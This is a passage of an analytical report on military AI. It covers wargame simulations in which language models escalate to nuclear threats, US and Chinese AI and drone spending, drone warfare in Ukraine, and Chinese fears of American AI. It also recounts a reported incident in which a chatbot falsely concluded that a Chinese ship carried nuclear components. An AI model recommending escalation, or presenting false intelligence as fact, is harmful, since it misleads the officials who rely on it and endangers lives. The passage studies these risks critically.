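These simulations are much more useful as evidence of how an AI adviser would behave than of how human leaders would. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. If a model tends to recommend threats, or changes its advice when someone rewords the question, its users need to know.

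Even these simulations provide only indirect evidence. Payne's models played leaders with biographies and personalities, whereas an adviser works for someone who can reject its advice. An army would also connect a model to the army's own documents and give it standing instructions. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the basic model, and recommend testing each system separately. None of these studies shows whether an officer would follow a model's recommendation.

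Treating models as substitutes for leaders is much harder to justify. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, call it a category error, because the purpose of a wargame is to study human judgement. They also explain why models might escalate more than people. Models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. In public, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. They express their doubts in private meetings, which are not in any model's training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training a model on different texts.

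*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that models can reproduce the overall pattern of human choices in games about trust and fairness. The match depends on the prompt and the sample, and some models are more generous than people. Researchers can check the models against thousands of human answers in those games, but they have no comparable data for nuclear war. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to explore theories of international relations, accordingly does not claim that they mirror human decision-makers or states.

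Panda and Reddie would rather use models to support human players. A model could write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond, or search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons didn't match their decisions.

### Different models on each side

If rival states took advice from different models, each would have to predict the advice of a model it did not use itself. Outcomes in Payne's games differed greatly between pairings of models. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game for each pairing, some of the difference may be luck.

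The models usually forecast each other fairly well. On a scale that goes up to 1,000, Claude's forecasts fell within 50 points of the rival's move 66% of the time, and Gemini's 51%. The forecasts failed when a rival broke its pattern. Gemini twice pointed to GPT-5.2's record of acting more mildly than it had signalled, just before GPT-5.2 launched the strikes that ended the game. When Claude went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 blamed poor self-control and missed the possibility that Claude had done so deliberately.

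Rival states would not necessarily be safer if they used the same model. When Claude played itself, the game turned nuclear on the fourth turn and was over by the seventh. Each copy treated the other's threats as credible and escalated in response.

A state that knew which model its rival used could run that model thousands of times to see how it reacts to a blockade or a troop movement. The results might mislead the state, because it would not know the rival's prompt, the rival might switch to a newer version, and the model could answer differently in a real crisis even if the prompt were the same. The danger would be greatest if the tests showed consistent restraint, because the state might then feel safe pushing harder, as Claude and Gemini did against GPT-5.2.

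## Spending and fielded weapons: are states reacting to each other?

If states are reacting to each other's military AI, their budgets and purchases should show signs of it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre looked for those signs and concluded that there was no AI arms race.

Scharre took his definition of an arms race from Wallace's 1979 study. Two states are in an arms race when military spending in both grows abnormally fast at the same time, and when their rivalry, rather than domestic pressure, causes the growth. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and shape their policies around each other. Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met these last two conditions but not the spending test. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7% of the total.

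Wallace's threshold of about 10% a year applies to growth in total military spending, whereas 0.7% is AI's share of one year's budget. Even if AI spending rose by 50% a year in an otherwise constant budget, its share would take almost five years to grow from 0.7% to 5%, so Scharre's test could miss the early years of a race. The 0.7% figure does show that in 2020 the United States was giving up very little to pay for military AI.

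Scharre still expected competition to make war faster and to tempt states to cut testing. Armed forces already tolerate many accidents. Over 5,000 American service members, for example, died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020. Scharre also thought a looser, biological sense of "arms race" might fit. Biologists use the term for a predator and its prey that keep adapting to each other, often without either gaining a lasting advantage. Two armies could race in this sense without spending much.

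### An "adoption competition"

In October 2025 Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that the United States and China were in an "adoption competition". Again using Bloomberg's work, he estimated that AI made up about 1% of the American defence budget, and he said that the Pentagon's real priority was the F-35 fighter. He thought that American laboratories might be six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but that the American military was at least five years behind those laboratories, so a one-year lead in research was meaningless.

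Suppose American forces field AI five years after American laboratories develop it, Chinese forces take four years after Chinese laboratories do, and Chinese laboratories are nine months behind American ones. Chinese forces would then be three months ahead in the AI they field. If American forces cut their delay to one month, they would be ahead by four years and eight months. A change in procurement rules could therefore alarm a rival more than a research breakthrough.

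### The American budget request for 2027

AI's share of the US defense budget would rise sharply if Congress approved the Pentagon's request for the 2027 fiscal year. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy out of a total of $1.45 trillion.

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
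|---|---|
| Buying drones and other uncrewed systems | 16.9 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying autonomous forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| Operators, training and support | 4.3 |
| Government-owned AI computing | 46.0 |
| Classified "AI-enabled deterrence" | 2.4 |
| Projects under the new AI strategy | 0.5 |

The full amount is 7% of the request. It falls to 3.7% without the drones, their supplies and crews, and counter-drone defences. Neither figure is directly comparable with Bloomberg's count for 2020, which covered research and development.

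The department also calls the drone money a multi-year investment, and MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, says the same of the computing money. If the Pentagon spread the $102.5 billion over four years, it would spend about 1.8% of a budget this size each year. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) lists only $29.5 billion for the computing programme. It doesn't explain why its figure is lower, though its figures leave out construction and operating costs.

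The increase for drones is easier to see. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes over $74 billion for drones and defences against them, counting money from other programmes. The year before, the Pentagon sought $16.5 billion for autonomous systems and counter-drone weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Most of the new money would go through one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Its budget would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) calls apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office.

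Congress may not provide the $102.5 billion, all of which depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’* reports that Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, thought a version with around $100 billion for defence had better prospects. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called passage an "open question" after the November 2026 elections. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that a Senate committee proposed $6.2 billion in the regular budget for drones and defences against them.

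Whether American spending passes Wallace's threshold depends on this bill. Defence funding for 2026 was $1.01 trillion. Before adjusting for inflation, it would rise by 44% if Congress approved everything, by about 19% with Rogers's smaller version, and by about 9% with no reconciliation money. Even a 44% rise would be weak evidence of an AI race, because AI and autonomy account for less than a quarter of the increase. Much of the rest would pay for factories, minerals and munitions. American forces had also been fighting Iran that year, which is another possible reason for the increase.

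### What the January 2026 strategy orders

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January tries to shorten the delay that Scharre described. In it Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told officials to arrange for the newest AI models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a first demonstration within six months:

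- Swarm Forge pairs elite military units with technology companies to try new ways of fighting with AI and against it.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry improves simulations, so that American forces stay ahead of enemies that use AI.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
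- Project Grant would replace fixed deterrent postures with what the memorandum calls "dynamic pressure".
- GenAI.mil gives three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models.
- Enterprise Agents automates office work.

Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A new board would meet every month and could waive any requirement that isn't in law. Officials who refused to share data would have to explain why within seven days, and exercises that made no meaningful use of AI could lose resources.

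Hegseth seems to count testing rules among the obstacles to rapid fielding, though his memorandum is ambiguous. It calls for removing "blockers" to a list of activities that includes test and evaluation, which could mean making tests easier to run. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests he sees testing rules as one of those policies. The 30-day deadline also supports this reading, because any test that took longer would finish after the model was in use.

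This is close to what the models of haste predict, except that Hegseth accepted more risk even though he claimed the United States already led its adversaries. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is well ahead can be careful without losing the race. Hegseth may have thought the lead was small or temporary, or that losing it would be intolerable.

The memorandum describes an "AI arms race" and mentions adversaries several times, but never names one. It says the race is "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's own private sector. Under Wallace's definition, growth with a domestic cause like this doesn't count as an arms race. In the Department of War's announcement, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the department's head of research, Emil Michael, likewise promised to match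 the speed of the American AI industry.

### China's programme and purchases

In October 2017 Xi Jinping called on the Chinese armed forces to speed up their "intelligentisation", and a 2019 defence white paper described intelligentised warfare as approaching. Chinese planners use the word for a third stage of modernisation, after mechanisation and the adoption of computer networks, in which AI helps forces gather information, make decisions and fight. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots, though the parade did not show how much these machines can do without an operator.

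China does not publish its total spending on military AI. The best-known estimate comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who examined Chinese military purchase records from 2020. They concluded that China was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, including software for analysing intelligence, predicting repairs and recognising targets. That was about 0.9% of the official defence budget, close to the share Scharre reported for the United States in the same year.

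Both numbers behind that percentage are uncertain. Public records leave out secret contracts, and the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China's real defence spending was 40% to 90% higher than the official figure. The percentage is also six years old, so it cannot show whether China has since increased its AI spending as sharply as the Pentagon now wants to increase its own.

China's official defence budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, below Wallace's threshold. Wallace's index would still give a high score if American spending rose by 44%, but that would be a one-sided build-up, which Diehl thought the index wrongly counted as a race. However, China could be moving money towards AI within its steadily growing budget.

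The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the American strategy as treating AI adoption as an operational race, won by the side that learns and fields fastest. If that's right, the most important figures would be how long each military takes to put a new model into use and how many units have it. Neither government publishes these figures.

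### Reaction, parallel modernisation and borrowing

Two states might buy similar weapons because they are reacting to each other, modernising in parallel, or copying what worked in somebody else's war. The reasons officials give for their purchases are imperfect evidence of which explanation applies, since naming a rival helps win funding, but those reasons differ from one decision to the next.

| Decision | Reason given | Best explanation |
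|---|---|---|
| American Replicator programme, 2023 | To counter China with large numbers of cheap drones | Reaction, mainly to China's ships and missiles |
| China's "intelligentisation", from 2017 | War is entering a new technological stage | Reaction or parallel modernisation |
| American AI strategy, January 2026 | To keep a lead over unnamed adversaries and match the pace of industry | A mixture of rivalry and domestic causes |
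| American drone request, April 2026 | Drones have changed the battlefield, as in Ukraine | Borrowing from another war |

Replicator is the clearest American reaction to China. The Pentagon announced it in 2023 as a strategic counter to China, according to Defense One (2026), but two years later it was struggling because Congress was unhappy with its progress and it had no steady funding. The Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025 and folded it into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. In Richardson's terms, the United States reacted to its rival, and then domestic politics slowed the reaction.

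When officials presented the far larger 2026 request, they pointed to Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed to work out how to use what it had seen there, including drones fighting other drones at low cost and in large numbers. This would be a reason to buy drones even if China had none. Chinese planners may still see the drones as a threat, because they have to plan for them whatever the Pentagon's reason for buying them.

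China's case is harder to judge. Xi's call came about six months after the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which is consistent with a reaction, but it also came during a worldwide boom in machine learning that would have interested any large military. Chinese writing about American threats to China's nuclear forces is better evidence of motive than the timing.

Congress may soon provide a useful test of China's motives by refusing most of the 2027 money. If China was arming out of fear of the United States, it should then slow down. But ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* reports that Michael has said the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. That would spoil the test, because US drone spending would continue despite the refusal.

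### Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the clearest action-reaction dynamic in recent military technology, because each army can recover the other's weapons from the battlefield and learn within weeks whether a countermeasure works.

| Development | Approximate date | What it responded to |
|---|---|---|
| Small attack drones steered by radio through a camera | Common from 2023 | A need for cheap, accurate weapons |
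| Jamming along much of the front | 2023 and 2024 | Radio control |
| Drones steered through a fibre-optic cable | Russia from 2024, Ukraine soon after | Jamming |
| Onboard guidance for the last part of the flight | Growing use from 2024 | Jamming |
| Drones that hunt other drones | Growing use from 2024 | Reconnaissance drones, then long-range attack drones |

Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, three times as many as in 2024. These are the ministry's own figures, and some of the planned drones may not have reached the front.

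The Royal United Services Institute, a research organisation in London, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones did not reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the operator's skill. Jamming was one of several reasons.

A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable cannot be jammed because it sends and receives no radio signals. The cable unwinds behind the drone for ten kilometres or more. The spool adds weight, and the cable can snag or break.

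Onboard guidance solves the same problem with software. The operator picks a target on the screen, and the drone follows it for the last part of the flight even if the signal drops. CSIS reported in 2025 that this could raise the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need about 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. These figures may describe good conditions and skilled crews, and the success rate would fall if the other side found camouflage that fooled the software.

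Interceptor drones are meant to be a cheaper way to shoot down attack drones. Russia has launched long-range attack drones at Ukrainian cities since 2022, sometimes hundreds in a night. The best air defence missiles can shoot them down but are far too expensive to use on all of them. The Department of War wants $6.1 billion for 1,429 of the Patriot system's PAC-3 missiles, or about $4.3 million each. In December 2025 it launched a programme to buy about 340,000 small drones for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov, or about $2,900 each. The price of one missile would buy more than 1,400 of these drones. At that price, an interceptor drone that hit only one time in ten would still cost far less per drone shot down.

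### How far autonomy has gone

The theory of delegation predicts that armies under this much pressure will hand more decisions to machines, but in Ukraine they have done so only partly. Scharre said in October 2025 that tens of thousands of drones were on the front lines, that people still controlled most of them remotely, and that the drones were not cooperating with one another. He expected large, self-coordinating swarms to arrive over several decades.

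Fibre-optic cables protected drones from jamming without AI and kept a person in control until impact. This is evidence that competition doesn't have to remove people from decisions in every round. Onboard guidance does remove them, but usually only after an operator has chosen the target. Neither army publishes how many of its drones can find targets without help, so nobody can say with much confidence how autonomous the drones are in late 2026.

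The American request for 2027 has a similar balance. It includes $53.6 billion for drones, of which $4.5 billion would go to software that helps them cooperate. That is less than a third of what the Pentagon wants for defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth plans to go from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. With so many machines, pressure to automate could come from a shortage of operators rather than a shortage of time.

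### Whether drones favour the defender

On land, drones seem to have helped whoever is holding ground. Scharre reports that troops can't gather for an assault without drones seeing them, so defenders know where to expect it. He thinks drones are one of many reasons the front has barely moved. He also argues that AI could make surprise attacks harder in general, since American intelligence and satellite images revealed Russia's preparations before the 2022 invasion.

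At sea, a similar technology favoured the attacker. Scharre says Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and sank or damaged several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. Ukraine was defending itself, but another state could use the same boats to attack a neighbour's navy. Drones are therefore hard to classify by Jervis's standard, because a rival can't tell from the weapons alone how their owner plans to use them.

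Short-range interceptor drones are easier to classify as defensive, so two rivals could both buy them without alarming each other much.

### What the war can say about peacetime

Russia and Ukraine were already fighting when this contest began, so it can't show whether drones make a war more likely to start. It also moved quickly because an army at war sees the enemy's weapons every day and can correct a false estimate. The United States and China are at peace and have no such check on their guesses about each other's software, so their reactions may be slower and less accurate.

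On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with more than a hundred small drones, launched from trucks it had smuggled deep into Russia. The attack bears directly on strategic stability because some of the bombers were of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, and its land-based and submarine-launched missiles were unharmed.

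The attack showed that a state doesn't need expensive missiles or satellites to reach part of a rival's nuclear force. In a crisis between nuclear powers, a government that feared such an attack might send its bombers into the air, which a rival could mistake for preparation to strike. Before a crisis, it could also build hardened shelters and surround its bases with interceptors, which would protect its bombers without threatening anyone else's.

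## What Chinese and American strategists write about each other's AI

The security dilemma depends on what governments fear, and their budgets and weapons are poor evidence of that. If China's leaders believe that American software can find their missile trucks, they have a reason to react whether or not it can. The leaders' discussions with each other are secret, so outsiders study what Chinese officers and scholars publish.

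### Chinese fears about American AI

On 23 November 2026 the New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent, also interviewed experts and former American officials. According to *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026), he found a fear that AI would help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles, leaving China too few to hit back. State B's leaders have the same fear in the satellite example.

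Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that China worries that the United States could strike a weapon as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*, a Taiwanese news report on the review. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing named three American capabilities that could together weaken China's ability to retaliate: AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence. Missile defence would have to stop only the few Chinese missiles left after the first two had been used.

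Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research institute, described a scenario in which AI and other technologies could cut the time the United States needs for a nuclear decision from between 15 and 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. According to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, the change would be in the information that reaches decision-makers before a launch order, and people would still make the decision.

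Even if American leaders decided faster, a Chinese mobile launcher could still move while the missile was in flight. Suppose a satellite spots a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour, American leaders take 30 minutes to decide to strike, and the missile takes another 30 minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 60 kilometres of where it was spotted. If the decision takes 90 seconds, that distance falls to 31.5 kilometres. The area to search shrinks by almost three-quarters, but it still covers about 3,100 square kilometres, so the United States would also have to keep tracking the launcher and redirect the missile in flight.

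American officials could describe software that assesses warning of an attack in seconds as defensive, because it would leave the president more time to check the warning. A Chinese planner may find this hard to believe. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so a planner who takes that promise seriously will see little need for the United States to retaliate quickly, and will suspect that it wants the speed for a first strike.

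La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) points out that Buckley's review contains no proof that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and no official statement from Beijing. *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses the working assumption that AI in nuclear forces mainly does support jobs, such as predicting when equipment will need repair, rather than targeting or advising leaders in a crisis.

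Some of the Chinese papers that Buckley read also examine how AI could help China's ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons, which fly very fast and can manoeuvre, get past an enemy's defences. Researchers at two Chinese military institutes warned this year that their own side's AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command.

### Why three reviews found different things

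Two research organisations had already published work on some of the same topics that year. In February, SIPRI published Lora Saalman's survey of how China, India and the United States are bringing AI into their nuclear forces. In March, RAND published a study of the Chinese military's writing on AI.

*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng that contains most of the fears in Buckley's review. Chen and Zhu argued that AI could be destabilising by making retaliation less credible, even if retaliation remained possible. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers already worried China and Russia, and that an arms race might force countries to field unsafe AI.

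Chen and Zhu also wrote that a country could respond by hardening its silos, attacking the enemy's sensors, or using deception, including images designed to fool recognition software. They admitted that such steps could make the security dilemma worse. They also thought that better reconnaissance could reassure governments that distrust each other by giving leaders more credible information. A researcher at Dalian Maritime University argued similarly in 2022 that AI could reduce misjudgement by making early warning more reliable.

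RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026) analyses statements by senior officers and more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025, mostly in 16 academic journals. The main subject was the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. One general wrote of "instant kills". Wang and colleagues found relatively little about escalation, which was central to Buckley's review.

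| Review | Material | Main subject | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Over 100 recent military and civilian studies, plus interviews | American AI and China's nuclear forces | A central worry |
| Saalman | Official documents and technical, media and industry reports from three countries | AI in nuclear policies and weapons | Both worry and optimism |
| Wang and colleagues | Over 100 articles from military-linked journals and newspapers | How the Chinese military wants to use AI | Little discussion |

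The reviews probably differ because they covered different authors. The RAND list includes *Tactical Missile Technology* and *Control Theory and Applications*, whose contributors are mostly engineers. An engineer, Chinese or American, who improves a drone's route-planning has no reason to discuss nuclear war in the same article. Buckley reviewed work on nuclear forces, where the subject is hard to avoid. His review is good evidence that some Chinese specialists have this fear, but it can't show how common the fear is in the Chinese military as a whole.

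The number of studies also overstates how much independent evidence there is. Saalman notes that Chinese analyses draw on Western writing and feature American systems prominently. Thirty Chinese papers expressing worry about the hunting of missile trucks could all rest on one American article. Chinese strategists also share theoretical terms with Western strategists. For example, *Chinese Perspectives on AI, Military Applications, and the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (Yuan, 2026) cites a 2024 Chinese article on how military AI changes the balance between offence and defence.

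### Whether researchers speak for leaders

Chinese professors' fears affect China's forces only if people with power share them. Wang and colleagues warn that journal articles may not represent what the military does. They often had to work from abstracts and could not reliably tell which articles mattered. They found conceptual discussion of faster decision-making and groups of cooperating machines, but no concrete applications in the publications. In January 2026, however, Chinese state television reported that Chinese researchers had tested a system in which one operator could control more than 200 drones.

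The scarcity of writing on escalation is just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that military authors may not care about the subject, may discuss it only in secret journals, or may leave it to civilians. If they discuss it only in secret journals, the discussions that would be most useful to outsiders are missing from the published record.

Authors can also have reasons to exaggerate. A Chinese researcher who describes American AI as formidable strengthens the case for funding Chinese AI, much as claims of a missile gap helped the American air force. Some writing is aimed at foreigners. When Google loosened its restrictions on military uses of AI, an official social media account of the Chinese military warned of "immeasurable risks to the world", while Chinese military engineers were publishing work on target recognition and drone swarms.

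Official documents are closer to the leadership but much vaguer. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control describes a "lean and effective" nuclear force with early warning, rapid response and the ability to get past missile defences. A government worried about a first strike would want these capabilities, but so would one that wanted a more usable nuclear force, so the list is weak evidence of China's motive. Xi Jinping led a meeting on military uses of AI in July 2026, which shows that the top leadership is paying attention to the subject but not which of the strategists' fears it shares.

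American evidence is different because serving commanders testify in public. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that people would keep the final authority. Five months earlier he had said that American superiority in AI let the United States integrate its conventional and nuclear forces more effectively, which would strengthen deterrence. Chinese analysts watch his former command closely, and his testimony gives them grounds to think it wants faster decisions. But Cotton never promised 90 seconds or said that the purpose was to disarm China.

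### What Americans see in Chinese AI

American writers often assume that China's aims are more aggressive than their own country's. For example, *How AI Would — and Wouldn't — Factor Into a U.S.-Chinese War* (War on the Rocks, 2022) says that Chinese investments in AI "prioritize near-term offensive capabilities", such as disrupting American sensors and communications, while American investments could improve readiness and help the armed services work together. But readiness also helps a force to attack, and a Chinese officer would probably call jamming American sensors near China's coast defensive.

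Bias explains only part of the contrast. The article is about a war that might begin with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would make China the attacker. Some Chinese writing also sounds like a bid for superiority. One professor at a Chinese military university wrote that AI should help create a "new generational gap" with the forces of developed countries. That sentence gives American readers some reason to treat China as the kind of rival in the deterrence model, one that wants gains. The Chinese papers on unreliable data and machine errors might reassure the same readers, but fewer people are likely to quote those.

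*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from Georgetown University's CSET, described misgivings among many Chinese experts about using untrustworthy AI in war, contrary to what some American discussions suggest. If the two countries are in a Stag Hunt, where each side would hold back if it expected the other to, American officials who think the Chinese military is indifferent to faulty software won't trust it enough to hold back themselves, even if Chinese officers would like more testing.

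People on each side also fear that the other will put AI to use faster. Jacob Stokes of CNAS told the Times that the American lead in advanced chips adds to Chinese concern. In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, Michael Horowitz worried that American companies might lead in research while bureaucracy slowed the government, so that China would "get there later, but adopt the upside faster". If leaders in both capitals hold these views, each government will think it is behind, and the need to catch up is a common argument for cutting tests.

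Some American strategists have similar fears about their own missiles. According to Saalman, a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, warned that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could expose American missile submarines, and suggested exploring missiles on trucks as a backup. Chinese researchers, meanwhile, worry that AI could expose missiles on trucks, and China has been testing missiles from submarines. Unless AI will soon be able to find both, at least one side is overestimating the danger to its own forces.

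### The Chinese nuclear build-up as a possible response

China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads and had loaded hundreds of missiles into the silo fields by January 2026, according to defence-industry.eu's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. The Pentagon expects China to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030. The United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800 warheads and keep more in storage.

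A larger Chinese arsenal can offset better American targeting. If China had 620 warheads and 5% survived an attack, it would have 31 left. With 1,000 warheads, it would still have 31 left if only 3.1% survived. Silos also use up the attacker's warheads. At two warheads per silo, destroying 320 silos would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the number the United States deploys.

The timing, however, suggests that AI was not the original cause of the expansion. Xi began it about ten years ago, according to Buckley's review, to make sure that enough missiles would survive a first strike. That was well before the recent advances in AI. Chinese scholars were already writing about AI and mobile launchers in 2018, but Acton's 2013 account shows that the worry about survival is older. AI seems more likely to have added to this worry than to have caused it.

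China's choice of silos is also ambiguous evidence of how worried it was about its missiles being found. Silos can't move, and outsiders found the Chinese ones in commercial satellite pictures, so AI does little to make them easier to locate. China could have built them because it was not very worried about this, or because its planners had lost faith in hiding and decided to rely on numbers or on firing before an attack arrived.

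Missile defence is a strong rival explanation for the build-up, because China would need more warheads to get through American interceptors even if AI made no progress. In January 2025 President Trump announced a much larger system, the Golden Dome. It came too late to explain the start of the build-up, but it gives China a reason to continue. China may also want to discourage the United States from defending Taiwan, or to have an arsenal that matches its status as a great power. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, treats China's motives as an open question and says the July missile test highlighted the uncertainty.

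China's reluctance to accept limits on its arsenal may also have more than one cause. La Nouvelle Tribune, citing the Times, reports that fear of American AI could make Beijing less open to limits. But China has about a third as many warheads as its rivals deploy, which gives it an obvious reason to refuse equal treatment now, with or without AI.

Whatever started the build-up, advocates of nuclear weapons in the United States now cite China's deployments as a reason to put more warheads on American missiles, according to SIPRI. The treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces no longer prevents this, because it expired in February 2026. If the United States adds warheads, Chinese researchers will have a reason to fear a first strike regardless of what American software can do.

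Spending on measures that specifically defeat recognition software, such as decoys, new camouflage, or the deceptive images that Chen and Zhu proposed in 2018, would be better evidence that China is responding to AI, because missile defence would give it little reason to hide its launchers better on the ground. But China would have strong reasons to keep these measures secret.

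## Near misses and automated systems that misfired

In the spring of 2026, a mistake by an American AI tool apparently put a Chinese ship in danger. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes the incident based on anonymous sources. Chinese strategists who write about American AI worry less about such mistakes than about the technology working as intended.

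### The Chinese ship

The United States was at war with Iran and had vowed to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

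The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. A chatbot's guess could therefore look just like a conclusion that several analysts had checked.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the error and called the operation off. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* sets out how many of CNN's sources supported each part of the story:

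| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
| The report "almost started a war" | One source |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in American intelligence | One source |
| What the cargo really was | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government tool | Unknown |

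The ship's name and the exact date are not public either, according to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*.

News outlets that retold CNN's story differ on two details that affect its lessons. Most say that the chatbot combined the public and secret information, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that the analyst fed it both. A chatbot that could search secret databases by itself was probably a government system. If the analyst supplied the secret material, the chatbot may or may not have been one. The outlets also differ on how officials found the error. Perfil says they went back to the original data and saw that the cargo didn't match, while others say only that officials learned a chatbot had produced the report. Of these two checks, only going back to the data would also catch a human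 analyst's mistakes.

The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN, and by early October neither the American nor the Chinese government appears to have confirmed or denied the story. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Their request does not confirm the story, even though Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* shows that the senators relied on public reports and wrote only of a "potential AI-hallucination", meaning a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.

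### How close it came to war

According to Perfil, there is too little public evidence to say whether the operation would have led to a clash. Several more things would have had to go wrong. As an invented example, suppose there was a 50% chance that officials would miss the error, a 20% chance that a boarding would kill someone, and a 10% chance that deaths would lead to fighting between the two countries' forces. The chance of fighting would then have been 1%, which is low but still an alarming risk to run because of a misread cargo list.

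American intelligence made a similar mistake in 1993, without AI. It wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships and aircraft followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China was furious and demanded an apology, but there was no fighting. This is a reason to doubt that a boarding in 2026 would have led straight to war, though in 1993 China agreed to the inspection and its navy was much weaker.

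### What kind of danger this was

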